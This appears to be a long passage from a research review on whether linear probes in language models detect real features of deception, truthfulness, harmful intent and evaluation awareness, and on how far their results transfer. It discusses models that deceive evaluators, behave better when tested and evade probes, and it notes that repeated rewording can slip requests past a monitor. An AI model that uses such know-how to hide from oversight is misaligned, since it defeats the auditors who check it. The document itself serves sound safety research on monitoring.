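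The result is evidence that role-play data can be used to fit a direction that works on another kind of deception, but it doesn't show that the same direction works on every kind. The procedure chose 13, 7 and 15 components for the three target datasets, and no component appears in all three sets. Five appear in two sets, while random choices would give about four. If the model had one general deception feature that these components captured well, the sets should have overlapped more.

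Yoo and Skapars also selected components without using any target data, which is a fairer test of transfer. GPT-5-mini read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and judged whether it would help detect deception elsewhere. A probe using the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. However, one of the top-rated components contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and an honest person may also decline to give details.

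Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, took their dimensions from characters that a model can play. They had Llama-3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and asked each character the same ten questions. They averaged the activations for each character and found the principal components of these averages, the first of which separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. Probes restricted to the first few components transferred better than ordinary probes for most pairs of deception datasets, though some scores fell when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Components from a combined set of deceptive and sycophantic characters also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy.

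The characters' answers came from prompts separate from the test datasets, so this is closer to a real prediction than choosing components by their target scores. But Mahadik and Skapars first explored several families of characters, and the main results show the first component for deception and the third for sycophancy. If test results influenced any of these choices, selection explains part of the improvement. A stronger test would fix the characters and the number of components before testing on datasets that nobody had examined.

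### Discovered or constructed?

Joint training gave similar results in two of these studies, but the researchers drew opposite conclusions. Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists, while Azizian and colleagues infer that separate directions can be added together without interfering with each other.

The second reading doesn't require a general feature. Suppose that each of ten domains has its own truth direction, and that truth in one domain has no effect along the other nine directions. The sum of the ten directions then separates true from false in every domain, and a space of 8,192 dimensions has ample room for ten such directions. If joint training would probably succeed either way, its success is little evidence for a general feature. Ying and colleagues' cross-validation held out examples but not whole domains, so the joint score doesn't show how well the probe would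 do on an eleventh domain.

A probe that sums separate directions also picks up noise from each one. If the noise is equal and independent along all ten directions, the separation s falls by a factor of √10. For a probe with s = 3, that would lower s to about 0.95 and AUROC from 0.98 to 0.75. The joint probe did almost as well as the best individual probes, which is some evidence for a common direction. But the loss would also be small if activations in one domain hardly varied along the other domains' directions.

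The case for a discovered direction is much better among the five kinds of truth. A probe trained only on definitions worked almost perfectly on empirical facts, which a purely local direction would not have done. On a smaller scale, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) similarly found that a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B carried the truth of facts the model had learned. Seven attempts to find a better description with more dimensions or layers failed.

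The evidence on sycophantic lying counts against a general feature. In the 70B chat model, the probe trained on four kinds of truth together scored only 0.62 on sycophantic lying, so good detection required training on sycophancy itself. A realist can reply that negation once looked just as bad, because probes trained on plain statements ranked negated ones backwards in early layers. In deeper layers, probes trained only on plain statements did work on negated ones, which showed that the model had a general truth direction there. Nobody has yet shown comparable transfer to sycophantic lying.

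On Dennett's view, the joint direction may count as a real pattern even if researchers constructed it, because it performs nearly as well as ten separate directions. But if it is only a sum of ten local directions, its success on those ten domains gives no reason to expect it to work on an eleventh.

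## Which further tests separate a real feature from a useful correlate?

A probe that works on new data may be reading the model's representation of its concept, or something else that occurs with the concept in both the old and new data. More transfer tests help only if they distinguish these two cases. Researchers can also compare the probe with one fitted to an untrained network, build data in which the concept and its likely cues don't occur together, or change the activations and measure the effect on the model's output.

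### Random labels and random networks

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task by itself, even if the network hasn't learned it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes on activations from the language model ELMo to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they also trained probes on a *control task*, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

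A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer did equally well on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. It also tended to label names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plurals, a mistake the linear probe made much less often.

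Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language, where "run" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends partly on the activations and not only on what the probe can memorise.

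The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a baseline, but its claim that high selectivity shows the activations genuinely encode the property is too strong for a concept like deception. Control tasks can reveal memorisation but not a surface cue that matches the label. Suppose every honest answer in a dataset ends with a full stop and no lie does. A probe that reads the full stop will be 100% accurate on the real labels and about 50% accurate on random ones, so it will be as selective as a probe can be.

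Another baseline keeps the labels and replaces the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. To catch similar errors with probes, the paper recommends refitting the probe on B copies of the network with random weights and calculating

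p = (1 + number of copies on which the probe does at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048). The paper ran this test with 100 random copies of BERT and probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat random guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only on the middle layers.

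These results show that beating random guessing is weak evidence that the network computed anything, because a word like "awful" often gives the answer away and a random network passes on much of its input. BERT may still represent sentiment. A third experiment randomised the layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, but kept its word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in places' locations. By the last layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the randomised copies, which is evidence that the model had learned something about location beyond what the embeddings contained.

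The truth probes that Bao and colleagues tested passed this kind of comparison. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 on the trained model to near chance on a model with random weights. But a probe that detects probable wording would also pass, because a network has to learn which wording is probable.

### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar and is more concerned with *identifiability*. A question about a network is identifiable if the permitted evidence leaves only one candidate answer, ignoring differences that don't matter. If two concepts give the same label to every example, more data of the same kind won't show which one a probe measures. Adding a new kind of evidence never enlarges the set of explanations that fit perfectly, and may reduce it to one.

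A classifier that sees only the text can help rule out some explanations, but how much it shows depends on the concept. Harmful intent is usually visible in a request, so a second language model reading the text might match even a perfect probe. A much simpler classifier, like the word-counting ones Wang and colleagues used, is a more useful comparison. For lies about a secret that the text doesn't reveal, any text-only classifier should perform at chance, so a better score means the dataset contains a cue.

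Researchers can also look for cues they haven't thought of by checking what a classifier responds to. Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this with a sparse autoencoder. Only their harmless dataset contained questions, so a dictionary entry that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests. They removed this difference and others in format before training their probes.

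Ordinary probes can reveal such cues too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The researchers first noticed this with an autoencoder. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation.

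Once researchers suspect a cue, they can collect examples with both the concept and the cue, only the concept, only the cue, and neither. They can then measure how much the probe's score changes when only the concept changes and when only the cue changes. If the cue has the larger effect, the probe will score examples with only the cue above examples with only the concept, as most of the probes did in the formatting test by von Klinski and colleagues.

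The DeepMind team built data like this for harmful intent. They added *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model comply, to harmful requests. They also put harmful text into innocuous requests, such as one that asked only for a word count. The test data had different jailbreaks, different innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals, and requests from other datasets. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the original kinds of data and 0.999 on the new kinds.

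The probe can't have relied on alarming words alone, since they appeared in both classes. But the team describes adding jailbreaks only to harmful requests, so a probe that recognised jailbreaks in general would have classified those examples correctly. Adding jailbreaks to harmless requests too would test whether the probe was doing this.

### Relations that hold across environments

To build such data, researchers must know which cues to vary. *Invariant prediction* can use differences between datasets that nobody designed. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed it to find the causes of an outcome Y among measured variables X₁, X₂ and so on. They need data from several environments, such as different experiments, and assume that for some set S of variables

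Y = μ + Σ γⱼXⱼ + ε, summing over the variables in S,

with the same μ, the same coefficients γⱼ and the same distribution of the noise ε in every environment. The noise must also be independent of the variables in S. The direct causes of Y form such a set if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes.

The method tests every subset of the variables to see whether its relation to Y stays the same in all environments. It then reports only the variables that all the passing subsets have in common. Suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with

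Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + δ,

where ε and δ are independent and each has a variance of 1. In one environment X₁ has a variance of 1, and in another it has a variance of 4.

| Variables used to predict Y | First environment | Second environment | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Y has variance 2 | Y has variance 5 | No |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | Yes |
| X₂ | ⅔ X₂ | ⅚ X₂ | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | ½ X₁ + ½ X₂ | ½ X₁ + ½ X₂ | Yes |

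The two passing sets have only X₁ in common, and X₁ is the cause. X₂ also predicts Y well, but its relation to Y changes with the environment.

Peters and colleagues prove that if the assumptions hold and each test has a 5% error rate, the method has at most a 5% chance of reporting any variable that isn't a cause. It may still miss real causes. With only one environment, it reports nothing, because even the empty set passes. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, intervening separately on each variable other than Y is one way to guarantee that the method finds every direct cause.

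A probe doesn't fit this setting because its label isn't an effect of the activations. If Y records whether the prompt told the model to lie, the instruction changes the activations, so the method should therefore identify no activation as a cause of the label. The assumptions also forbid intervening on Y, which researchers do when they decide how many lies go into each dataset.

Even a perfectly stable variable for lying would fail the original test, because the chance that an answer with a given score is a lie depends on how common lies are. Suppose a probe score is always nine times as likely for a lie as for an honest answer. If half the answers are lies, an answer with that score has a 90% chance of being a lie. If only one answer in a hundred is a lie, the chance is about 8%. The distribution of scores among lies, and among honest answers, is what should stay roughly the same. Stability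 of this kind across very different datasets is some evidence for a real feature, but the theorem doesn't cover it, and a cue common to all the datasets could also produce it.

Invariant prediction fits better when the outcome is something the model does, such as refusing a request, because activations cause refusals. Researchers would still have to choose a few candidate directions in advance, since 8,192 dimensions have 2⁸¹⁹² subsets, too many to test. Activations outside the chosen set could also act as hidden variables. Researchers with full access to a network can usually run a simpler test by changing an activation and checking whether the model still refuses.

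### What changing the activations can show

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels: associations in observed data, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself justify a claim at a higher one. For a direction that seems to represent refusal, the claims and the evidence they need are roughly these:

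| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Refusal can be decoded at this layer | A probe predicts refusals on held-out prompts |
| Changing the direction changes how often the model refuses these kinds of prompt | An intervention on such prompts |
| The model would have refused this particular request if the activation had been different | A counterfactual for that request, with a clear account of what stays fixed |
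| The direction is the model's own variable for refusal | Effects that transfer to new distributions, are specific to refusal, and combine as expected with the model's other computations |

Joshi and colleagues applied this scheme to 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on how readers interpret verbs like "encodes". Joshi and colleagues often treated these verbs as causal, but some researchers may use them more loosely.

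A small example shows why decoding and steering can give different results. Let c be +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer, and let n be unrelated noise. A network has three activations, h₁ = c + n, h₂ = n and h₃ = c. Its later layers use h₁ − h₂, which equals c, to choose the output, and they ignore h₃.

| Activation | Can a probe read c from it alone? | Does changing it affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
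| h₁ = c + n | Yes, with errors if the noise is large | Yes |
| h₂ = n | No | Yes |
| h₃ = c | Yes, perfectly | No |

A probe that reads only h₃ has a perfect score, but steering along its direction does nothing, so it would meet Harding's information criterion and fail the use criterion. Jayabahu's second truth probe may be a real example, since it classified perfectly but steering along its direction hardly changed any answers.

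Steering can also work along a direction that isn't the model's variable. Lowering h₂ by 2 raises h₁ − h₂ from −1 to +1, which turns an honest answer into a lie, even though h₂ alone carries no information about lying. In general, if later layers respond to v·h, adding αw to the activation changes that response by α(w·v). Any direction w that isn't at right angles to v will therefore have some effect if α is large enough. A good control is to steer with the same strength along random directions and along directions for other concepts.

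Joshi and colleagues call a direction that reliably changes behaviour a "control handle". Such a direction may mix several concepts, or act through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse more often might represent harm, politeness or the opening words of a typical refusal. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to show that the direction has the same effect on unfamiliar prompts and doesn't change unrelated behaviour.

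Erasing a direction has a different weakness: it can miss a feature that the network uses, because another part of the network may carry the same information. *The Dead Salmons* gives an example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two internal variables A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B still carries the value of X. A researcher who tried only this might conclude that the network doesn't use A. But when X is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that the network uses both. The paper uses the term *overdetermination* for cases like this, where each of several paths can produce the behaviour alone, and recommends a wider range of interventions as the main remedy.

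An *interchange intervention* copies a value from the network's run on one prompt into its run on another. This avoids setting a variable to a value it never takes, though the resulting combination of activations may still be unusual. To test a deception direction, researchers could copy its value from a lie into an honest answer and check whether the model now lies. A lie would be better evidence than a change in tone or fluency. Even so, according to the paper, two incompatible explanations can score equally high.

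### Do sparse autoencoders transfer better?

Sparse autoencoders provide a more direct test of whether features are real. If an autoencoder's dictionary entries, called *latents*, correspond to variables the model uses, a probe restricted to a few relevant latents should have fewer chances to learn surface cues. We might therefore expect it to transfer better to new data than an ordinary probe, which can use every dimension of the activation.

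Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoder probes with ordinary probes on Gemma-2-9B, using 113 datasets. They used separate validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, and an autoencoder probe won on only 14. For eight datasets, they also tested the probes on data with a different distribution. Some of these test sets were translations, some altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of standard language tests. The autoencoder probes often transferred worse than ordinary logistic regression.

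A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active in English and inactive in French. It may be a real variable for the English phrase, but it isn't one for the concept of a living room.

Surface cues explained only a small part of the probes' failures on shifted data. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for a test of whether a passage answers a question. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

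Heindrich, Torr and colleagues studied whether a model represents that it can answer a question in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025). They chose latents in Gemma 2 using 2,000 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable. On similar questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. The researchers then tested both on four other datasets, including equations with unknown variables and questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities.

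Both methods had mixed results. At the later of the two layers Heindrich and colleagues tested, several latents and the linear probe did well on equations. A few latents also did fairly well on celebrities, where the linear probe did badly, but the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. When they searched these other datasets directly, they found good latents for all three, even at the earlier layer. But these were not the latents they had found using the original questions, and combining several of the original latents worked no better than using the best one alone. This looks more like separate features for separate kinds of question than one variable for answerability, though an autoencoder can also split a single variable into several latents.

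The DeepMind team expected autoencoder probes to have an advantage on their data about harmful intent. A probe that used one latent couldn't fit even the training data well. A probe that used about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kinds, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks and datasets, where the ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

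They also trained linear probes on the activations as rebuilt by the autoencoder. These probes performed worse than probes on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar test data and 0.048 on the new data. So the autoencoder lost some information that mattered much more for transfer than for familiar requests. This information might have included a general feature for harmful intent.

### What the autoencoder results say about realism

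These results count against four claims taken together: that the model has a variable for the concept, that the autoencoder found it at the chosen layer, that it matches the human labels, and that using it would improve transfer. Someone who thinks the feature is real can keep the first claim and give up one of the others. The DeepMind team lists several explanations, including that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, and that the autoencoder learned the relevant concepts badly.

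Sam Marks, who studied truth directions with Tegmark, doubts the last claim. He expects that probes restricted to a few latents might not transfer much better even if an autoencoder decomposed the activations perfectly. Surface cues would have latents too, and training wouldn't necessarily favor the latents for the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. Another objection, raised in a discussion of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, is that a model may represent a concept with a few features at a layer the researchers didn't use. Probing the wrong layer would hurt a probe with few latents more than an ordinary one.

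The model's concept may also differ slightly from ours. A participant in the same discussion as Marks imagines a model with a variable for "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. An autoencoder could recover this variable perfectly and still score lower on the benchmark than a linear probe, because the probe is trained on the benchmark's labels. The realist would be right that the model has a variable, but it wouldn't be the one safety researchers want to monitor.

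The participant suggests that a better test for this case is to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people label the request. If the latents correspond to the model's own variables, they should predict its behavior better than they match human labels. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest testing probes on small models trained to play board games, because researchers already know which features those models use. Researchers could then check whether a probe that reads a true feature transfers better than one that doesn't.

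## What justifies relying on a probe where nobody has tested it?

Auditors most need a probe where nobody can check its answers, because a lie detector would add little if they could already tell which of a model's statements were lies. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the FAR.AI Deception Team (2026) worries most about a model that becomes misaligned, deceives its evaluators, and then does harm after release, for instance by poisoning the training data of later models. Researchers can imitate such a model, but they can't collect labelled lies from one they haven't caught.

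Asking the model doesn't solve the problem. Economists can get honest forecasts from people by paying for accuracy. One scheme pays someone who gives a claim the probability x

1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true, and 1 − x² dollars if it is false.

People can be paid for reporting probabilities in a way that makes them expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believe. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it, which is one of their reasons for looking inside the model instead of relying on its reports.

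The FAR.AI team also favours this approach, but thinks too little research has explored how anyone can be confident that a method trained on one distribution will work on another. Realists and instrumentalists answer this question differently, and their answers require different evidence.

### The realist's justification

A realist can argue for relying on a deception probe in an untested setting as follows:

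1. The network has a variable for deception.
2. The network uses this variable in the new setting.
3. The probe reads the variable there.
4. Nobody has changed the network's weights since researchers established all this, or the changes didn't affect the variable or how well the probe reads it.
5. Therefore, the probe should detect deception in the new setting.

The FAR.AI team gives a reason to believe that the variable exists. A model could learn to answer "No" automatically when asked if it is misaligned. But to deceive people only when it won't get caught, or to invent plausible excuses, it probably needs a consistent representation of the truth it is hiding and of the fact that it is being deceptive. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that tracking truth may help a model predict text, even though it isn't trained to track truth. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans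 for reproductive success and still produced a species that tracks the truth in some areas.

These arguments make it plausible that a deceptive model represents something relevant, but they don't show that it uses the same representation for every kind of deception, or that a linear probe can read it.

A model that has a deception variable may not use it everywhere. If training has made the model deny having a certain goal automatically, without using that variable, a probe that reads the variable perfectly will still miss the false denial, which an auditor would want to know about.

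A probe can also miss a variable that the model is using. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on long prompts, a linear direction responded to harmful requests, but a probe that averaged the direction's scores over all the tokens missed nearly all of them.

Further training can make a probe less accurate even if it preserves the variable. The FAR.AI team thinks that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, rarely builds entirely new representations, and that suppressing old ones tends to make the model less capable. But training could change a variable's direction. Suppose a probe's average scores for lies and honest answers are three standard deviations apart, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. If training turns the variable's direction by 60 degrees and the noise stays the same, the probe picks up only half of the difference (cos 60° = 0.5). Its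 AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 75% to 20%. Llorente-Saguer found a similar loss of recall when moving a direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version.

Someone who is 90% confident in each of the four premises, given that the earlier ones are true, should be about 66% confident that all four are true, since 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. If one of them is false, the probe might still work, but the realist would no longer have a reason to expect it to.

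### The instrumentalist's justification

An instrumentalist relies on the probe's record. This is reasonable when the new cases come from the same population as the test cases, and statistics can then put an upper limit on the risk of error.

Suppose researchers choose 13 domains at random from all those where a probe might run, and the probe passes in every one. If it fails in a share p of all domains, the chance of 13 passes is (1 − p)¹³. This equals 5% when

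p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

So even with no failures, the researchers can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. They would need 59 domains without a failure to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

This calculation counts domains, not examples. Testing 100,000 prompts from 13 domains gives a precise score for each domain, but only 13 observations of how well the probe works when the domain changes. If the 13 datasets came from only three prompt templates, and datasets with the same template always passed or failed together, there would be only three observations, and the limit would be 63%.

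Benchmarks aren't a random sample either. Researchers choose settings where they can get a model to misbehave and can label the result. The benchmarks therefore omit lies that leave no evidence of the model's real belief, which are the lies an auditor would most want a probe to detect. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

The limit also applies to an average over domains, so it is little help when someone is looking for a weak spot. If a probe misses 5% of harmful requests, and each rewording of a request has an independent 5% chance of getting past it, a user who tries 20 rewordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

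A company can get better evidence of a harmful-intent probe's accuracy by randomly sampling conversations from real use and asking experts to label them. The sample represents the conversations the probe will be used on, at least until users change their behaviour. This is much harder for deception, because experts can't reliably label it. The instrumentalist's justification is therefore easiest to get for probes whose outputs people could check themselves.

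### A limit on the error in a new domain

A result from machine learning theory seems to offer more, because it covers a new domain that differs from the old one. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2010. Let e_S(h) be the share of mistakes that a probe h makes in the *source* domain, where researchers have labels, and e_T(h) the share it makes in the *target* domain, where they want to use it. Then

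e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + D + λ.

D measures how much the two domains differ for linear probes. Two probes may disagree more often in the source domain than in the target domain, or less often, and D is the largest such gap for any pair of probes. (Ben-David and colleagues write it as half of a quantity they call a divergence.) The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single probe can achieve.

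The proof is short. Let h* be the probe with the smallest total error. Whenever h is wrong in the target domain, either h* is wrong too or the two probes disagree, so

e_T(h) ≤ e_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).

By the definition of D, the probes disagree at most D more often in the target domain than in the source domain. In the source domain, they can disagree only when one of them is wrong. Therefore

P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + D ≤ e_S(h) + e_S(h*) + D.

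Combining the two lines gives the result, because e_S(h*) + e_T(h*) is λ.

The success of joint training shows only that λ is small, which is not enough reason to trust probes on new data. In the two-dimensional network described earlier, true statements have the activation (1, 1) in one domain and (1, −1) in the other, with the signs reversed for false statements. The direction (1, 0) makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is 0. A probe with the direction (1, 2) also makes no mistakes in the first domain. In the second, it gives true statements a score of 1 − 2 = −1 and false ones a score of +1, so it gets every one wrong. The two probes agree on every statement in the first domain and disagree on every statement in the second, so D is 1. The formula therefore allows an error of 100%, which is the second probe's actual error in the second domain.

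An auditor could use the joint probe itself, as Ying and colleagues' results might suggest. Its error would be small in all the domains used to train it. But for another domain, D might be large, and λ would be unknown because calculating it requires labels from that domain.

Researchers can estimate D without labels, but it is often large. D is at least the difference between how often a probe flags text from the source and how often it flags text from the target. If a linear probe can identify which domain a text came from with 90% accuracy on each, it flags 90% of the text from one domain and 10% from the other, so D is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The formula then can't rule out an error of 80%. Domains are often this easy to tell apart in high-dimensional activations, as Fomin found with harmful-intent datasets.

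A probe can still do well when the limit is large, because D allows for the worst pair of probes, whereas the proof needs only the disagreement between h and h*. A realist who thinks that the probe reads the model's own variable is in effect claiming that h is almost the same as h*, so they rarely disagree in any domain. If so, the probe will do about as well in the new domain as h* does. But that claim is about the network and can't be derived from the formula.

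### Which facts could support the inference?

In 2003, the philosopher John Norton proposed a *material theory of induction*, which holds that facts about the subject, not a universal rule, justify an inference from observed cases to new ones. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all bismuth does, but we can't infer that all wax melts at 91°C because a few samples did. The two inferences have the same form, but bismuth is an element, and elements are generally uniform in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

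The inference "The probe worked in 13 domains, so it will work in the next one" could be like either example. On Norton's view, we should ask which fact about the model would support it, as the fact about elements did in the earlier example. There are several candidates.

The fact that the same weights process every prompt is too weak to justify relying on a probe where nobody has tested it, because the same weights can compute different things for different prompts. Many of the published probes that failed read a network with fixed weights.

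Knowing how the model computes whether a statement is true would give much more support. Suppose researchers found that the same small group of components does this for questions about cities, chemistry and computer code, and that later layers read the result along one direction. They could then check whether those components are active in a new setting, and whether changing the direction there changes the model's answers as expected. Neither check requires labeling the new answers as true or false. If both succeeded, the researchers would have reason to expect the probe to work in that setting, even though nobody had measured its accuracy there.

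Knowing how the new setting differs from the tested one can also help justify relying on a probe. If the settings differ only in language, and the model handles both languages with the same middle layers, it is reasonable to expect a probe on those layers to transfer. But sharing layers across languages gives no reason to expect that a probe that detects lies told on request will also detect unprompted ones.

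Joshi and colleagues recommend a related idea from causal inference, *transportability*, which concerns when a conclusion from one setting carries over to another. They also stress that what researchers can learn depends on the tests available. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, seem identical to someone who can only look at them, weigh them and pick them up, but a magnet would distinguish them. Similarly, two directions might give the same scores in every domain tested so far, even though only one affects the model's output.

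Norton's theory doesn't favour realism as such. If someone chose the test domains at random from the right population, that is also a local fact, and it supports the instrumentalist's inference. An instrumentalist could even appeal to a regularity across models. If truth probes had transferred from trivia to medicine in each of 59 randomly chosen models of the same kind, that would support using one in the next such model, whatever explained the transfer.

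Critics of the theory object that such facts need inductive support, which needs further facts, and so on. Norton replies that the facts can support one another, like the stones in an arch. Probes face a simpler practical problem, which is that researchers haven't yet established most of the facts an auditor would want to use.

### What the two views advise

Suppose a company retrains a model that already has a deception probe. A realist would check whether the variable survived, for example by running the old probe and a newly fitted one on the same data and testing whether steering along each direction still has the same effect. If little has changed, the realist can rely on the old test results for the new version. An instrumentalist would treat those results as describing a different model, and would have to either start testing again or count model updates instead of domains. If the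 old probe has kept working after 13 earlier updates, the upper limit on its failure rate is again about 21%, assuming the next update is like the others.

A single failure matters more to a realist than to an instrumentalist. If a probe misses an obvious lie, it may have been tracking something else all along, which would undermine the earlier successes too. Or the model may have believed the false statement, in which case the probe was right. The realist needs to find out which. An instrumentalist just adds the failure to the record, so one failure in 13 random domains raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 21% to about 32%. The realist's approach can reveal where else the probe will fail, but it also makes failures easier to explain away. A realist who blames a failure on the model's beliefs should have to use that explanation to predict something new, such as how the model will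 answer related questions.

Realists and instrumentalists also differ when a probe contradicts a model's behaviour, for instance by flagging an answer that seems honest. A realist with good evidence for the variable would take this as a sign that the model may be hiding something. An instrumentalist would ask how often the probe had been right in such disagreements, which may be much less often than its overall record suggests. Suppose a probe and a human reviewer agree on 9,900 of 10,000 answers and are right about all of them, and the probe is right about 40 of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is 99.4%, but it is right in only 40% of the disagreements, which are the only cases where it gives the auditor new information.

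Realists and instrumentalists both have reason to distrust a probe if the model may have been trained to score low on it. The model may have become more honest, or its activations may have changed so that the probe no longer detects dishonesty. For a realist, the training may have broken the connection between the variable and the probe. For an instrumentalist, the probe's earlier record no longer applies, because the training selected for low scores. The FAR.AI team is more optimistic about ordinary reinforcement learning. It believes that hiding from probes is harder than hiding from monitors that read the output, partly because this kind of training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs, and it reports surprisingly little optimisation against probes in its own experiments. Even so, realists and instrumentalists could agree to keep one probe out of training and use it only for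 testing.

They should also agree that in an untested setting, a probe's positive results deserve more trust than its negative ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is being deceptive, and the probe has a 1% false-positive rate. In the new setting, the probe is equally likely to work and catch 95% of lies, or to be useless and flag only 1% of them, the same rate as for honest statements.

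| | Chance of deception after an alarm | Chance of deception after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The probe certainly works | 91% | 0.6% |
| There is an even chance that it is useless | 84% | 5.5% |

Doubts about the probe hardly change what an auditor should conclude when it raises an alarm, but they make the remaining risk about ten times as large when it doesn't. This assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 1%, which it often doesn't on new data. But people can investigate an alarm and find out if it was false, whereas they have nothing to investigate when the probe raises no alarm.

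### An audit that relied on silent probes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the company's pre-release tests of the model, used probes to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good behaviour in an audit is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. The same concern applies to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues from the company's alignment assessment that severe, pervasive misalignment would probably have been noticed, but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

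For Sonnet 5, Anthropic made three probes by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts. One used a single pair of sentences, one describing the model as being tested through a simulated conversation and the other describing it as having a conversation. The other two probes used sets of generated prompts about being monitored and about behaving differently when observed. For each transcript, Anthropic took 300 tokens from the model's turns, found each probe's highest score, and averaged the three. It then calculated the AUROC of this average for telling audit transcripts from real coding sessions.

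The probes were best at separating real sessions from audits that were entirely invented and simulated. They couldn't separate real sessions from audits that Anthropic had built from real ones. Anthropic also asked the model how likely each transcript was to be a test. These ratings did separate real sessions from the audits built from real sessions, but not from invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. Anthropic said the results suggest that building audits from real transcripts makes them more realistic. It also warned that the probes may encode "spurious concepts" and that the model's later reasoning may not reflect its state during the original task.

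The labels in this comparison record whether a transcript was an audit, not whether the model thought it was one. An instrumentalist can therefore accept that the probe scores didn't separate the two sets of transcripts. The conclusion about how realistic the situation appears to the model goes further. Without labelled examples of awareness in long coding sessions, it needs the realist's justification, which requires that the model has a variable for being tested, uses it during such sessions, and has it in a form that probes built from short descriptions can detect.

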